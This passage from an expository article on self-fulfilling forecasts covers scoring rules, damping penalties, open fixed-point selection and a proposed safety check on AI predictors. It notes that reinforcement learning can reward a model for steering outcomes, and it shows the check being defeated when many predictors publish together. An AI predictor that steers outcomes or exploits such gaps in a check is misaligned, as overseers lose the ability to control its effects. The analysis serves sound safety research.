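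The method can still work when predictors have different owners, provided they serve one client. A central bank deciding whether to lend to a troubled bank could hire two firms, keep their forecasts private and pay each according to how far its score exceeds the other's. The payment has to depend on the size of the difference, because a prize for first place would encourage the firms to exaggerate, as contests do. The firms would also gain nothing jointly by colluding, because their rewards add up to zero whatever they agree.

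A public market has no such client. The "action" there is the combined response of thousands of traders, and none of them can choose it. A firm could still subtract its rivals' published scores from its own during training, but this would change nothing in ordinary gradient training, which treats both the outcome and the rivals' forecasts as fixed. The subtraction could matter in reinforcement learning, or when choosing between models by their track records, because both can reward a model for steering the outcome.

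### Holding forecasts near a reference

When retraining diverges, firms can damp it. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest penalizing each predictor, in its loss, for its squared distance from a fixed reference model. If the penalty has weight λᵢ, the entries of the reflexivity matrix fall from aᵢⱼ/μᵢ to aᵢⱼ/(μᵢ + λᵢ). A large enough penalty brings the spectral radius below 1, which guarantees convergence. They note that the penalty generally moves the equilibrium too.

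The ten erasure-trained firms whose forecasts rose without limit had a spectral radius of 1.08. With a loss of half the squared error, μ is 1, and a penalty with weight 0.2 lowers the radius to 0.9. The company would earn 6 without forecasts.

| Reference forecast | Penalty weight | Forecast the firms settle on | Profit when all publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 9.5 | 13.8 |
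| 6 | 5 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 24.7 | 32.1 |

A light penalty stops the explosion but leaves the profit at seven times its undisturbed level. A heavy penalty works well if the reference is right, but setting it correctly requires the firms to already know roughly what would happen without forecasts. If they don't, the penalty keeps their forecasts close to a wrong reference.

The penalty also makes predictors less honest. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that adding it to a scoring rule makes the rule improper, even for events that forecasts can't affect. With a penalty weight of 1 and a reference of 0.3, a predictor that assigns an event a probability of 0.7 gets its best expected score by reporting 0.5.

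Firms could instead penalise departures from their own previous model, so that each retraining moves only part of the way to the new fit. This doesn't change the equilibrium. On the road that jams with probability 1 − p, where full corrections alternate between 0.3 and 0.7, a half-step reaches 0.5 at once. But smaller steps don't help when positive feedback is too strong. With a radius of 1.08, half-steps still increase the distance from equilibrium by 4% each round.

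In the bank example, the choice of a fixed reference can determine whether the outcome is calm or panic, and whoever makes that choice may not realise it. Suppose firms train on ordinary days without erasure. If the reference is 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.034 removes the panic equilibrium. If the reference is 0.8, perhaps because someone saved the model during the fraud scare, a weight of 0.12 removes the calm equilibrium, and a run follows 88% of the time.

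### Choosing a fixed point openly

Heitzig prefers a rule that leaves the oracle no choice about what to report. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, which must contain exactly those that could result from readers acting on the set or any part of it. If several sets qualify, the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster-Tarski theorem on ordered sets guarantees that a smallest one exists, even if readers' responses are discontinuous.

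Suppose the oracle reports an interval, the outcome rises continuously with the forecast, and announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than its individual values would. The interval then runs from the outcome without a forecast to the fixed point that repeatedly revising the forecast would reach from there. That is 0.3 to 0.6 for the share, and the single value 0.1 for the bank, because the bank's outcome without a forecast is already a fixed point.

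Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-confirming value, which for the bank would have to cover everything from 0.1 to 0.9. The designer chooses between the two versions, and the oracle then has no discretion. The rule doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, so if a bank would suffer a run without any forecast, the narrow version reports the run.

Bengio and colleagues want safety to influence which forecast is chosen, so the auditable code that makes the selection can favour low predicted harm. It can also favour a small gap between the forecast and the outcome it would produce, which is useful when no fixed point exists.

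These criteria can conflict. At the school with the 70% cutoff, publishing exactly 70% gives the smallest gap but gets the student no help. Publishing 69.9% makes the gap slightly larger but raises the student's chance of graduating from 60% to 80%. An auditor could confirm that the code followed either criterion, so the school still has to choose one.

### When several owners each choose

The result of Heitzig's rule depends on whether a firm treats its rivals as part of the world. When thirty other firms publish 0.79 for the bank, the chance of a run without the thirty-first firm's forecast is 79%. Starting from there, the rule has that firm report an interval from 0.79 to 0.81. If all the firms applied the rule together, starting from the chance of a run without any forecasts, they would report 0.1.

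The safety check that Bengio and colleagues propose has a similar weakness, because a guarantee that holds for one predictor could fail for several. The check blocks a forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding it. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) When thirty-one firms publish 0.79, each firm's forecast raises the log-odds of a run by only 0.14, so a limit of 0.2 would allow all of them. Together, the forecasts raise the log-odds by 3.65, taking the chance of a run from 10% to 81%.

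Owners who follow different rules can also make each other's forecasts wrong. Suppose two equal firms forecast the bank run. One selects 0.1 because it is the least harmful fixed point, and the other selects 0.9 because it expects a panic. The average forecast is 0.5, which leads to a run 48% of the time. Either forecast would have been correct if both firms had published it, but each is now off by about 40 points.

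Open selection therefore works only if the firms use the same rule and the same baseline. Shared silent days could supply the baseline, which a firm also needs to choose a sensible reference for damping. Agreeing on the rule is harder, because whoever writes it gains as much influence as a single dominant forecaster would have. Nearly everyone would choose calm for the bank, but people who own a share would want a different fixed point from people who hope to buy it cheaply.
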